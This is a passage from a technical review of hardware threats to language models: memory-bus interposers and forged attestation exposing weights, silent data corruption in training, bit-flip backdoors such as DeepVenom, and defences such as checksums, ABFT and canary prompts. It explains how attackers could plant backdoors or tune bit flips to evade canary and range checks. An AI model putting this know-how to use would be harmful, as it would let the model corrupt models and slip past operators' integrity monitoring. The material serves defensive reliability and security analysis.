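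Intel and AMD responded with firmware that checks for false memory sizes when the machine starts. In 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham got around this check with Battering RAM, which uses an interposer between the processor and a memory module. The interposer behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only afterwards. KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros.

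Intel confirms that Battering RAM gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory protected by SGX, which Plundervolt also attacked. The published attack did not target a language model, but in principle this access would let an attacker change any weight of a model running inside SGX. Ordinary ECC might not detect redirected data, because the module would return an intact block with matching check bits, but from the wrong place.

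The other two attacks of 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, only read data. Both work because current server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address into the same scrambled value. An attacker who knows some of the possible values can build a dictionary of their scrambled forms and use it to identify data passing over the bus. This doesn't work well for arbitrary data, but it can recover a secret key from a calculation that keeps using a small set of known values.

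WireTap did this with DDR4 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended it to DDR5 in *TEE.fail*, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. They contrast this cost with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

| Attack | Reads protected data? | Alters memory? | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Yes, in encrypted form | Yes | Fakes AMD reports |
| Battering RAM | Yes | Yes | Can expose Intel's SGX signing keys |
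| WireTap | Yes, by matching scrambled values | No | Can expose Intel's SGX signing keys |
| TEE.fail | Yes, by matching scrambled values | No | Forges Intel reports and reuses an NVIDIA report from another computer |

### What a forged report means for a model on a GPU

Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel server that was fully up to date. With that key, they could claim in a signed report that any computer was running in a protected environment. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own.

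One target, the front end of a language-model service, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any hardware protection. A customer who checked the attestation reports would have had no reason to suspect that the operator could read the conversations.

A company's private weights would be at risk in the same way. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that a customer can release the key to an encrypted model once attestation succeeds. If the attestation report is false, the key goes to the attacker, who can then copy the weights or change them with ordinary software. TEE.fail can therefore remove the protection that makes a model hard to corrupt, though it doesn't corrupt the model itself.

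The attack succeeded because a protected GPU depends on a protected main processor. It didn't break the encryption between the processor and the GPU or read the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV as the processor technologies that NVIDIA's system requires. TEE.fail extracted secrets from both, although the attestation key it obtained was Intel's.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker could use software alone, without touching the bus, to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. The attack exploits flaws in firmware and access control, so it isn't a fault attack, but it undermines the same kind of report.

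### Which links NVIDIA protects

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU can't directly read the customer's protected main memory. Instead, the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it. The machine's owner can reach the buffer, but any change to the data would make the check fail. Blackwell GPUs with suitable processors can encrypt the PCIe link directly and skip the buffer.

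Protection between GPUs came later. On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, data crosses NVLink unencrypted in the multi-GPU mode. NVIDIA says it left encryption out to improve performance. One customer gets all eight GPUs and the switches between them, so no other customer can use those links, but anyone who could tap the wiring could read the activations.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. That is a lot of data to encrypt, since VentureBeat lists an NVLink speed of 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU in a Blackwell rack.

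| Link or memory | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Server main memory | The main processor encrypts it | The main processor encrypts it |
| PCIe between processor and GPU | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted and authenticated |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Firewalls block access from outside, encryption unclear | Encryption unclear |
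| Network between servers | Needs separate protection | Needs separate protection |

NVIDIA's white paper is not entirely consistent. It states that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted with AES-GCM, which includes authentication, but it also describes the unencrypted NVLink mode on Hopper. It mentions NVLink encryption for Blackwell, and the AES-GCM requirement implies that those links are authenticated too, but NVIDIA could make this clearer.

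GPU memory is also hard to assess. ACM Queue describes a protected region of Hopper's HBM that the main processor and other GPUs can't access. This access control doesn't require the memory to be encrypted. It would stop another device from writing to the weights through PCIe or NVLink, but it wouldn't prevent a disturbance inside the memory.

Outside researchers have had trouble checking NVIDIA's confidential computing design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls the published information "fragmented and incomplete" and notes that only the driver's kernel module is open source. The research team had to make informed guesses about some components. It also reported security weaknesses to NVIDIA, so the company's description shouldn't be the only basis for trusting the system.

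Performance is now a weaker reason to leave this protection off. In NVIDIA's own test of a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion weights, confidential computing reduced tokens per second by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. The largest loss came with 128 simultaneous requests and short prompts. The blog's headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance is therefore closer to a good case than a typical one.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises rack-wide protection for the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system. This would help with models too large for eight GPUs, but a training run spanning many racks would still send data over an ordinary network.

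### Do these attacks count?

Intel and AMD both consider interposer attacks outside what their products are designed to stop. Intel keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes. Server processors lack that protection so that they can support as much as a terabyte. The older design would have been far too small for a 16-gigabyte language model.

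The vendors' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre to keep intruders away from its machines. It is less convincing when the customer uses confidential computing because they don't trust the operator, who can open the server at any time.

NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but promises protection against basic ones, and lists interposers on PCIe and main memory among the attacks NVIDIA wants to stop. But NVIDIA leaves main-memory encryption to Intel and AMD, which don't promise to stop interposers there. A customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could expect more protection than the complete system provides.

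Intel says that its newer Xeon processors have a memory-integrity mode that helps against redirected addresses, as in Battering RAM. The mode detects changes to memory but doesn't hide repeated values, so it wouldn't by itself prevent the reading in WireTap and TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption with a processor update.

Customers can also check where a machine is. They can accept attestation only from processors known to be in a secure building, or ask the cloud provider to confirm that a processor belongs to it. Either check requires some of the trust in the operator that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

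### PCIe, NVLink and the network

None of these attacks altered data as it crossed PCIe, NVLink or a training network. The Rowhammer attacks through plug-in devices and network cards used a link to reach memory and flipped bits there, but the link delivered its data correctly.

PCIe would probably be the easiest of the three to tamper with physically, because many GPUs plug into a standard slot. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that engineers commonly place analysers there to record traffic. A device that changed the traffic would have to work at full speed and also replace the checksum. It would have to be in place when the service loaded the weights. Loading a 16-gigabyte model over PCIe can take less than a second, but an attacker who could restart the service could make it load the weights again.

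NVLink is a different target because activations cross it continuously, but an attacker would have to keep altering them to make a model consistently unreliable. On an eight-GPU server, its connections run across a dense circuit board, so inserting a device there is much harder than inserting one in a PCIe slot.

A network between servers is more accessible, since an attacker may be able to take over a switch remotely. InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, uses checksums but doesn't normally encrypt or authenticate the data. A compromised switch could in principle alter activations, or gradients during training, without any physical fault. Operators can prevent this by having the servers at both ends authenticate the data with a key that the equipment in between never has.

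## What would a hardware fault do to a training run, and who could cause one?

Accidental hardware faults already disrupt large training runs. Meta counted six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Tung and colleagues put this at 1.4 percent of the unexpected interruptions, which implies more than 400 in total. In its *Gemini* report (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

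These figures leave out faults that nobody noticed. For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because something looked wrong, and 6 percent of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one confirmed case per 6,700 steps. This count also excludes any fault that left the monitored values looking normal.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large training cluster where, as at ByteDance, errors came mainly from computing circuits, which ECC doesn't cover.

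### How one GPU's error reaches every copy

In data-parallel training, many GPUs or groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model, and each copy works on different text. Each copy predicts its text in the forward pass, then calculates the gradient, which contains one number for each weight, in the backward pass. The GPUs then average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update.

Suppose one of 1,024 GPUs computes 1,000,000 for one number in the gradient, while the others compute values near zero. The average across all the GPUs is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,024, or about 977.

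Training software usually limits the damage by clipping, which scales the whole gradient down when its length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) exceeds a limit, often 1. If the gradient would have had a length of 1 without the fault, a wrong number of 977 raises the length to √(977² + 1²), or about 977. Clipping to a length of 1 then divides every number by about 977, so the wrong number becomes about 1 and the correct numbers become too small to matter much, effectively wasting the cluster's work on that step.

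The error also stays in the optimizer's running averages. Optimizers in the common Adam family keep two for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and move the weight in proportion to m/√v. If each step keeps 90 percent of the old m and 99.9 percent of the old v, the wrong gradient value of 1 raises m to 0.1 and √v to about 0.03.

In a model with a billion weights, a gradient of length 1 has typical values of only about 0.00003. If a fault raises one of those values to about 1, the Adam optimizer first moves the corresponding weight too far. It then hardly moves the weight at all, because it divides each update by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient, and √v is now far too large. It takes roughly 14,000 steps for √v to return to normal if each step keeps 99.9 percent of v, or about 350 if each step keeps 95 percent. One such weight among a billion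 hardly matters, but a fault can corrupt thousands of values at once.

Clipping doesn't help against small, repeated errors. If the faulty GPU adds 0.03 to the same number at every step, the average rises by about 0.00003, which is as large as a typical healthy value but barely changes the gradient's length. The error pushes the corresponding weight in the same direction every time without looking unusual.

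Overflow can make the gradient's length infinite even if every number in the gradient is finite, because 10^20 squares to 10^40, which is more than a 32-bit floating-point number can hold. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that clipping then divides by infinity and turns every gradient into zero. The weights move only on momentum from earlier steps. If one GPU reports an invalid number, every copy of the model receives an invalid average.

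Once the GPUs have averaged their gradients, every copy of the model contains the same error, so comparing the copies' weights doesn't reveal it. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, adds that the average no longer shows which GPU produced the error. Checkpoints saved afterwards also contain the error, and their checksums still match.

### What real defective machines did

Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. They used software that makes healthy machines give identical results, so any difference came from the hardware. The models resembled Llama 3 8B, some with half as many layers.

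In the first experiment, the team compared the results inside every layer and corrected the faulty machine before it continued. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. The worst one got almost 3 percent of the values wrong in the attention calculation, which relates tokens to one another. Most of the others got fewer than one in 100,000 wrong.

The gradient changed less than some of the individual errors would suggest. In the worst case, the faulty gradient differed from the correct one by 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's length.

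During pretraining, the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) looked almost the same on faulty and healthy machines, but their models' weights slowly drifted apart. One faulty machine worked correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift.

A faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models' answers differed no more than they did when the training examples were in a different order.

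The exception was a model trained on one machine for a reading-comprehension task. Its loss jumped near the end of training, and it scored zero, compared with 90.8 percent for the model trained on the healthy machine. Other runs had similar jumps earlier and recovered, so the timing seems to have mattered.

In these tests, a single faulty machine trained the whole model. In a large cluster, the same defect would usually do less damage because healthy GPUs would dilute its errors. But the first experiment probably understates how often errors occur, because the constant comparisons left the machines less busy. One machine that rarely made errors in that experiment made them at every step when the team compared results less often.

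### Which faults do lasting damage?

Real defects are rare and hard to control, so most studies simulate them. Altenbernd and colleagues trained Llama-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a single GPU. They flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications and restored them afterwards, so only the calculation was wrong.

Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Nearly all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass, while faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances. Without gradient clipping, a single huge gradient could stop training, because the optimizer's running average of squared gradients became infinite and the optimizer divided by its square root.

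Frequent faults did much more damage than rare ones. In the smallest model, faults in one of every 1,000 steps had no measurable effect on the loss, which stayed at 4.30. Faults in one of every ten steps raised it to 4.77, and faults at every step raised it to 7.38.

In a longer test, the team caused a fault about once every 100 steps, choosing places and bits where faults did a lot of harm. After 10,000 steps, the largest model's loss was 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. Across the models, the faulty runs ended with losses that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The fault rate was much higher than in a real cluster, so this stress test doesn't predict how much harm faults would do there.

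Some forward-pass faults do lasting harm without causing a large jump in the loss. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two models with about 130 million weights. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, changed the loss only slightly at first but caused the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger jumps that faded. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time, which may explain why forward-pass faults mattered more here than in the other study.

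*LLM-PRISM* covers permanent defects, including those that cause errors only some of the time. The researchers simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, recorded the resulting patterns of wrong values, and reproduced them in software during 7,664 training runs of two GPT-2 versions, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 physical H100s, with simulated errors on one of them.

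The table gives the results for the smaller model in three number formats. A run is "unchanged" if its final perplexity was within 1 percent of normal, which is about how much healthy runs differed from one another.

| Format | Unchanged | Changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The researchers rank FP8 as the most resilient format, but only among runs that finished, and FP8 runs crashed most often. An operator may still prefer a crash, because it is much easier to notice than a model that has become slightly worse.

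Faults in up to 1 percent of training steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but faults in 5 percent or more did harm. Even with a fault at every step, the typical FP16 run finished close to the normal perplexity of 28.54, but the worst 5 percent of runs ended above 192. Early faults did more harm than late ones. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on language tests, so checking perplexity alone can miss damage.

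Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs reduced them to a sixteenth of their size. According to the researchers, errors in the forward pass are not diluted this way because they occur before the GPUs communicate. That is only partly convincing, since the resulting gradient is still averaged. A likelier reason is that one wrong activation can spoil a GPU's gradients for many weights. Dilution should be stronger in a cluster with thousands of GPUs than in this experiment, but much larger models may also react differently.

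A common safeguard is to skip a training step if the loss is infinite or invalid. In *LLM-PRISM*, this safeguard turned many crashes into brief disturbances. But it doesn't directly detect most wrong values. In circuit simulations by Tung and colleagues, only 1.01 percent of about 600 million corrupted values were infinite or invalid. The check can still catch some of these faults, because a single invalid value can make the loss invalid and a large finite error may overflow later.

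The same simulations show why flipping one exponent bit is an imperfect substitute for a real defect. Fraction bits flipped more often than exponent bits, which should make a typical wrong value less harmful. But defects in a GPU's control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of a processing block's output. The simulations did not include a training job, so they don't measure the effect on a model.

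### Who could cause a fault on purpose?

Large training clusters usually have only one tenant and mostly use HBM with ECC, so the known Rowhammer attacks on GPUs are unlikely to work there. A deliberate fault would therefore more likely come from someone with greater access.

An insider with administrator rights could change the training data, the code or a checkpoint directly. A hardware fault would be harder to control, but it would look like an ordinary defect, so engineers might replace the GPU without suspecting anyone. A fault could also delay training without damaging the model. Wang cites a report that finding a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days, during which the rest of the cluster may have to wait.

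Compromised drivers or management software could set an unsafe voltage or clock speed, as the Lightning attack did on consumer graphics cards. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes an accident in which a diagnostic tool removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock speed, and the GPUs slowed down during training. A slower clock doesn't cause wrong results, but the incident shows that management software can change the clock during a real training job.

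A supplier could deliver chips that fail only under certain conditions. Tests on delivery might miss these faults, as they miss many accidental defects. But the supplier wouldn't normally know which part of a model a chip would process, so it could more plausibly slow or spoil a run than plant a particular behaviour.

Fine-tuning on rented or shared hardware is more exposed. It often needs only one or a few GPUs, so there is little or no averaging to dilute an error. If the job runs on a shared GDDR6 card with ECC off, another user may be able to flip bits in the weights or take control of the card. The hardware's owner could also be the attacker.

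In a large cluster, an attacker who controls one GPU has limited influence. To change the average of 1,024 gradients by a chosen amount, the attacker must add an error 1,024 times as large to that GPU's gradient. Gradient clipping limits the effect of a very large error, and a small error has to recur often and push the weights in the direction the attacker wants.

The optimizer's state could be a better target than the gradients. To save memory, many training systems divide it among the GPUs, so each part exists only once. An error there enters after the gradients are averaged, so healthy GPUs can't dilute it. Wang's system, which finds faults by comparing GPUs, doesn't check these parts because there is no second copy to compare.

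### Backdoors planted during training

The first well-known attack of this kind is *FooBaR*, published by Breier, Hou and colleagues in 2021. While a network is training, the attacker disturbs some of its activation functions, the steps that pass a signal on or block it. After training, the attacker calculates inputs that have the same effect on those steps as the faults did, and the network misclassifies these inputs without any further fault. The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers, using simulated faults.

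*DeepVenom*, by Cai, Yao and colleagues (2024), is a successor tested on real hardware. Its attack planted a backdoor by using Rowhammer to flip bits in a model's weights during fine-tuning. It repeated the flips so that further training would not erase the backdoor. The attack worked on machines with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but the targets were again image models.

None of the language-model studies discussed here reports a deliberate hardware-fault attack on a training run. But they are mainly about reliability, so they are weak evidence on whether such an attack is publicly known or has happened.

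The two image-model attacks suggest that fine-tuning a language model would be an easier target than pretraining. A planted change would have to survive far fewer updates, and the attacker could often study the public model in advance. Someone who can alter the training data could still plant a backdoor much more simply that way.

### Catching faults while training runs

When training Gemini 2.5, Google repeated only the steps with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. This found faulty chips within minutes, while in earlier runs the search had sometimes taken many hours. The method can't find a fault that doesn't produce a suspicious measurement, and Ma and colleagues saw several machines corrupt the weights they were training while the loss looked normal.

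Repeating a calculation on the same GPU can also miss a permanent defect, because the GPU may produce the same wrong result, as some of the faulty ByteDance GPUs did.

Altenbernd and colleagues' software monitors the size of the weight updates instead. It repeats a training step if that size changes suddenly, especially when the gradient's length has also jumped. This added about 1 percent to the training time and brought the loss back to normal for all three model sizes. But the team turned the fault off during the repeat, and had chosen bits whose flips usually cause a visible jump.

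Xia and colleagues tested this method and several others under the same conditions. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B from random weights on six GPUs and simulated 813 faults per run. Each fault corrupted either 10 or 100,000 values. Each table cell lists the Llama result first.

| Protection | Extra training time | Perplexity increase, 10 wrong values | Perplexity increase, 100,000 wrong values |
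|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.0 / 5.4 | Training failed |
| Check for infinite or invalid numbers | About 0% | 4.0 / 5.4 | 28.6 / 36.9 |
| Checksums in attention | 7.7% / 36.7% | 4.1 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 37.1 |
| Watching update sizes | 12.1% / 11.2% | 2.5 / 3.2 | 1.3 / 1.1 |
| TrainSDC | 1.7% / 6.8% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Watching update sizes worked better against the larger faults, probably because they are easier to detect. Its time overhead was also about ten times what Altenbernd and colleagues measured. This may be because each step in this test processed 48 pieces of text instead of 512, so a fixed overhead per step took up a larger share of the time.

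TrainSDC did best, but its developers ran the comparison and designed it for this type of fault. It recalculates queries and keys, and compares GPUs to see whether one layer's output has grown abnormally. It also makes bit flips in gradients less harmful by multiplying the gradients by 2^15, then dividing them by the same factor before the update.

The multiplication helps because it turns some exponent bits from 0 to 1. For example, if a gradient value is 2^−20 in BF16, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 makes it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the value is 2^−5 and that bit is already 1, so the same flip makes it 65,536 times smaller. The top exponent bit is still 0 in any number smaller than 2, so an attacker who could choose which bit to flip could still do damage by flipping that one.

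The layer comparison missed many faults, especially when few values were wrong. In separate tests with 10 wrong values, it missed 31 of 48 faults in the Llama model and 41 of 48 in the Qwen model. With 100,000 wrong values, it missed 7 and 16, respectively. Many of the missed faults were probably harmless, since both models still trained almost normally. The comparison raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps. TrainSDC also assumes that faults are temporary, so a GPU that miscalculated the queries and keys in the same way twice would pass the check.

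Comparing different GPUs avoids this problem. Wang's system gives the same input to several GPUs that hold the same part of the model and looks for one whose output differs from the majority. Wang calculates, rather than measures, an overhead of 3 ÷ (20 × 50) = 0.003, or 0.3 percent, for a 50-layer model if the system tests three versions of the input on one layer every 20 steps. The method can miss a fault that occurs between checks or in another layer, and an attacker who controls most of the GPUs being compared can determine the majority result.

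Some training systems also compare hashes, short fingerprints of data that change if the data does. In the Laguna project, hash checks found defective GPUs as well as software bugs that had made the copies differ. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that checksums of the weights and optimizer state can't detect a wrong gradient once averaging has spread it to every copy. Ma and colleagues found that checksums for individual matrix multiplications did not reliably detect the errors on their defective machines.

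A customer who pays someone else to fine-tune a model may not trust the provider's checks. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), an auditor repeats selected parts of the training and compares them with a sealed record. Tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly, so even a one-bit difference would be meaningful. The audit can still miss a fault in a part that the auditor doesn't repeat. If a fault affected one of 60 intervals and the auditor repeated six at random, the chance of finding it would be 10 percent.

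## How can an operator detect or undo a corrupted model?

A deployed model's weights should never change, so an operator can find a flipped bit by comparing them with an earlier record. Arithmetic errors leave the weights intact, so the operator has to check the calculations or the answers to find them. These methods apply whether an attacker, a cosmic ray or a defective chip caused the fault.

### Checksums for the weights

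The usual weight checksum is a hash of all the bytes. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single bit gives a completely different result. The operator stores the hash of a trusted copy and regularly compares it with a new hash of the weights in GPU memory, because hashing only the file on the drive would miss a bit flip in memory. The hash should also cover the scale factors and other small parameters, since they can be as sensitive as the weights.

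A model with 70 billion two-byte weights fills 140 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 2 terabytes per second, reading all the weights takes 0.07 seconds. Checking them every minute therefore uses about 0.12 percent of the memory's time, but a wrong weight can stay in use for up to a minute. Checking every second would shorten that to a second but use 7 percent of the memory's time.

These figures are a minimum, because computing the hash also takes time. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes a Rowhammer attack on image classifiers that uses a GPU sharing main memory with the processor. In that paper, a SHA-256 check of 24.3 mebibytes of weights took 206 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 140 gigabytes would take about 19 minutes. A data-centre GPU could hash many pieces in parallel, but an operator would have to measure how close it gets to 0.07 seconds.

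A check during loading would have missed the BridgeHammer attack, which changed the weights after the program had loaded them and before it classified anything. The team ran its check right before the first classification and detected the changes, but the check ran only once, so it would miss any later changes.

Rowhammer's slowness is not a good reason to leave long gaps between checks. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue in *LM-Fix* that it makes such gaps safe, citing the 30 hours per memory bank in *GPUHammer*. But most of those hours go into finding weak cells, which an attacker can do without touching the model. In *DeepHammer*, the final stage took less than two minutes.

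An operator can also hash the model in blocks. With 1,400 blocks of 100 megabytes, the hashes take up about 45 kilobytes, and a mismatch shows which block to reload. An operator can use fewer resources by monitoring only the most sensitive weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this with a secret key, but an attacker may find damaging bits outside the protected set.

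### Checking matrix multiplications

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a technique called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) uses row and column sums to check it. Suppose the activations are the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
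| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column sum | 62 | 72 | |

The software can work out the product's row and column sums without using the product itself. The rows of weights add up to 11 and 15, so the product's row sums should be 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The columns of activations add up to 4 and 6, so the product's column sums should be 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

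If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the sums of the second row and second column are each 8 too high. The wrong number is where they cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it. For large matrices, the check needs far fewer calculations than the multiplication.

Several errors can cancel out. For example, adding 1 to the 19 and the 50 while subtracting 1 from the 22 and the 43 leaves every sum unchanged. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the columns by random factors before adding them. For INT8 models, whose products are whole numbers, the chance of missing an error is then at most 1 in 2^141.

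The random check adds a lot of computing time. On an H100, it took 49 percent as long as the multiplication for matrices 16,384 numbers wide, and 11 percent for matrices four times as wide. In a medical language model, the check eliminated every observed silent error, but the model processed 30 percent less text in the same time.

### Why small errors get through

Floating-point numbers are harder to check because the computer rounds them. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. If the correct products in a row are 301 and 405, the computer rounds them to 300 and 404. The stored values add up to 704 instead of the predicted 706, even though no fault has occurred. The check therefore has to tolerate a difference of at least 2. If a fault then flips the lowest bit of the 300, the value becomes 302 and the row adds up to 706, which matches the predicted sum.

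The classical formula for this tolerance does not work for long rows in BF16. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured about 80 million error-free rows on one GPU and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400 simulated flips of a single exponent bit, or 76 percent, below the 90 percent target Khosla had set beforehand. It caught none of the 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

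In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) calculate the tolerance from the spread of the numbers in each matrix. Their check caught every simulated flip in the four highest exponent bits of BF16, but at most a fifth of the flips in the lowest exponent bit. It raised no false alarms on 111 weight matrices from LLaMA-7B. On Huawei's Ascend chips, multiplications with the check took 12 percent longer on average. Gao and colleagues also point out that checking the result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits allows a tolerance about a thousand times smaller.

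Missing the smallest errors may not matter much. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flips in low-order bits are almost harmless to a language model. But real defects can be harder to catch than simulated ones. Khosla notes that a similar check flagged errors on only one of the 15 defective machines in Ma and colleagues' training study.

Operators can save time by checking only the most sensitive multiplications. Huang and colleagues protected the layers whose output is no wider than their input, because errors there do more damage. This prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss in three language models while covering about 31 percent of the multiplication work. The time saving is estimated from operation counts, not measured.

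### When the weight was already wrong

A calculation that uses a wrong weight can still pass a matrix check. Suppose the 8 in the example becomes 12 before the software adds up the weights. The rows of weights now add up to 11 and 19, so the predicted row sums are 49 and 109. The product has the same row sums because it uses the same wrong weight.

Storing the sums of the weights in advance solves part of this problem. With the old sums of 11 and 15, the prediction would still be 41 and 93, and the mismatch would reveal the changed weight. *GCN-ABFT* (2024), a design for networks that process graphs, calculates these sums in advance or while loading the weights. Napolean and colleagues store the sums to save time, which made the check more than six times as fast for the matrix shape used to generate one token.

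Checking against stored sums can't reveal a weight that was already wrong when the software calculated those sums. In floating-point models, the check must also allow for rounding, so it can miss a small change. Napolean and colleagues leave memory faults to ECC and did not test their method for this use.

### Limits on activations and weights

Software can limit the damage from an error, without identifying it, by capping activations. In the earlier normalization example, one error of 1,000 shrank all the correct numbers to about a sixteenth of their size. If the software caps values at 10, the correct numbers shrink by only about 1 percent. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines such caps with matrix checksums in the attention calculation.

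The limit has to allow for a language model's natural outliers. But if one channel normally reaches 6 and its neighbours stay below 0.2, a shared limit of 6 would let values in those neighbours grow to 30 times their usual maximum.

An attacker can also do damage within the limits. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) tested a defence called Ranger on image classifiers. The attack flipped bits in biases, the constants a layer adds to its results. Flipping a high bit pushed a whole channel to its highest or lowest permitted value for every image, and the limit kept it there.

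Limits on the weights have the same weakness. In *BitHydra*, Yan and colleagues restricted each layer's weights to their original range. This noticeably helped only one of three language models, and 79 percent of that model's answers still ran to the length limit. The search in *SBFA* accepts only flips that keep weights within the normal range, so such a limit would not affect them.

### A test prompt with an exact result

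After the model generates each answer, and before the user sees it, *LM-Fix* runs a fixed test prompt through the model. It compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored reference and treats any difference as a fault.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights, 500,000 times per model. With a test prompt of 200 tokens, the check detected 91.1 to 99.8 percent of the flips and added 1.0 to 7.7 percent to the running time. The abstract reports more than 94 percent detection, but five of the ten models fell short of that with this prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens raised detection to between 96.8 and 99.9 percent but added up to 29 percent to the running time.

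The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits, where rounding can erase their effect before it reaches the last layer. They did not noticeably change the models' perplexity.

The exact comparison works only if a healthy machine always gives identical results. Khosla found that all 44 calculations tested on one GPU did so, but warns against assuming the same for other hardware or software. An operator would have to make a new reference after changing the hardware or software.

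The paper claims that the method also covers arithmetic faults. That should hold for a defect that persists until the test prompt runs, but the test would miss a single wrong multiplication that occurred earlier, during a user's answer.

A test prompt also can't reveal an error in a part of the model that it doesn't activate. This could be a serious gap for mixture-of-experts models, because one prompt may not activate every expert. None of the ten models in the test were of this type.

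### Canary prompts and comparing replicas

An operator can mix canary prompts, which are questions with known answers, into ordinary requests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses ten simple questions, such as the capital of France, and compares the model's answers with stored ones. The method is meant to detect hidden behaviour learned in training, but it would also detect a hardware fault that damaged these answers.

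If a fault makes a fraction q of answers wrong, k independent canaries have a 1 − (1 − q)^k chance of detecting it. A model that no longer gives usable answers fails the first canary. If only 1 percent of answers are wrong, 100 canaries have a 63 percent chance of detecting the fault, and about 300 are needed for a 95 percent chance.

Canaries are weak against targeted attacks. *TFL* searched for bit flips that change the answers to one or two chosen questions. In *BridgeHammer*, one classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, but it gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 90 percent of images with the trigger.

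An attacker who knows the canaries can also look for flips that leave the model's answers to them unchanged, so the operator should keep the canaries secret and vary them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested secret questions that changed with every session. A simple method still recognized 38 to 60 percent of them because they were short and factual. Copies of real requests would be harder to recognize.

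An operator with several copies of a model can send the same request to two of them and compare the answers. The copies should be on different machines, because two programs on one machine may share the same damaged weights. They also have to choose tokens in the same way, since random sampling gives different answers even on healthy machines. Comparing every request doubles the work, so an operator might compare only a small sample. With three copies, a majority can show which one is wrong.

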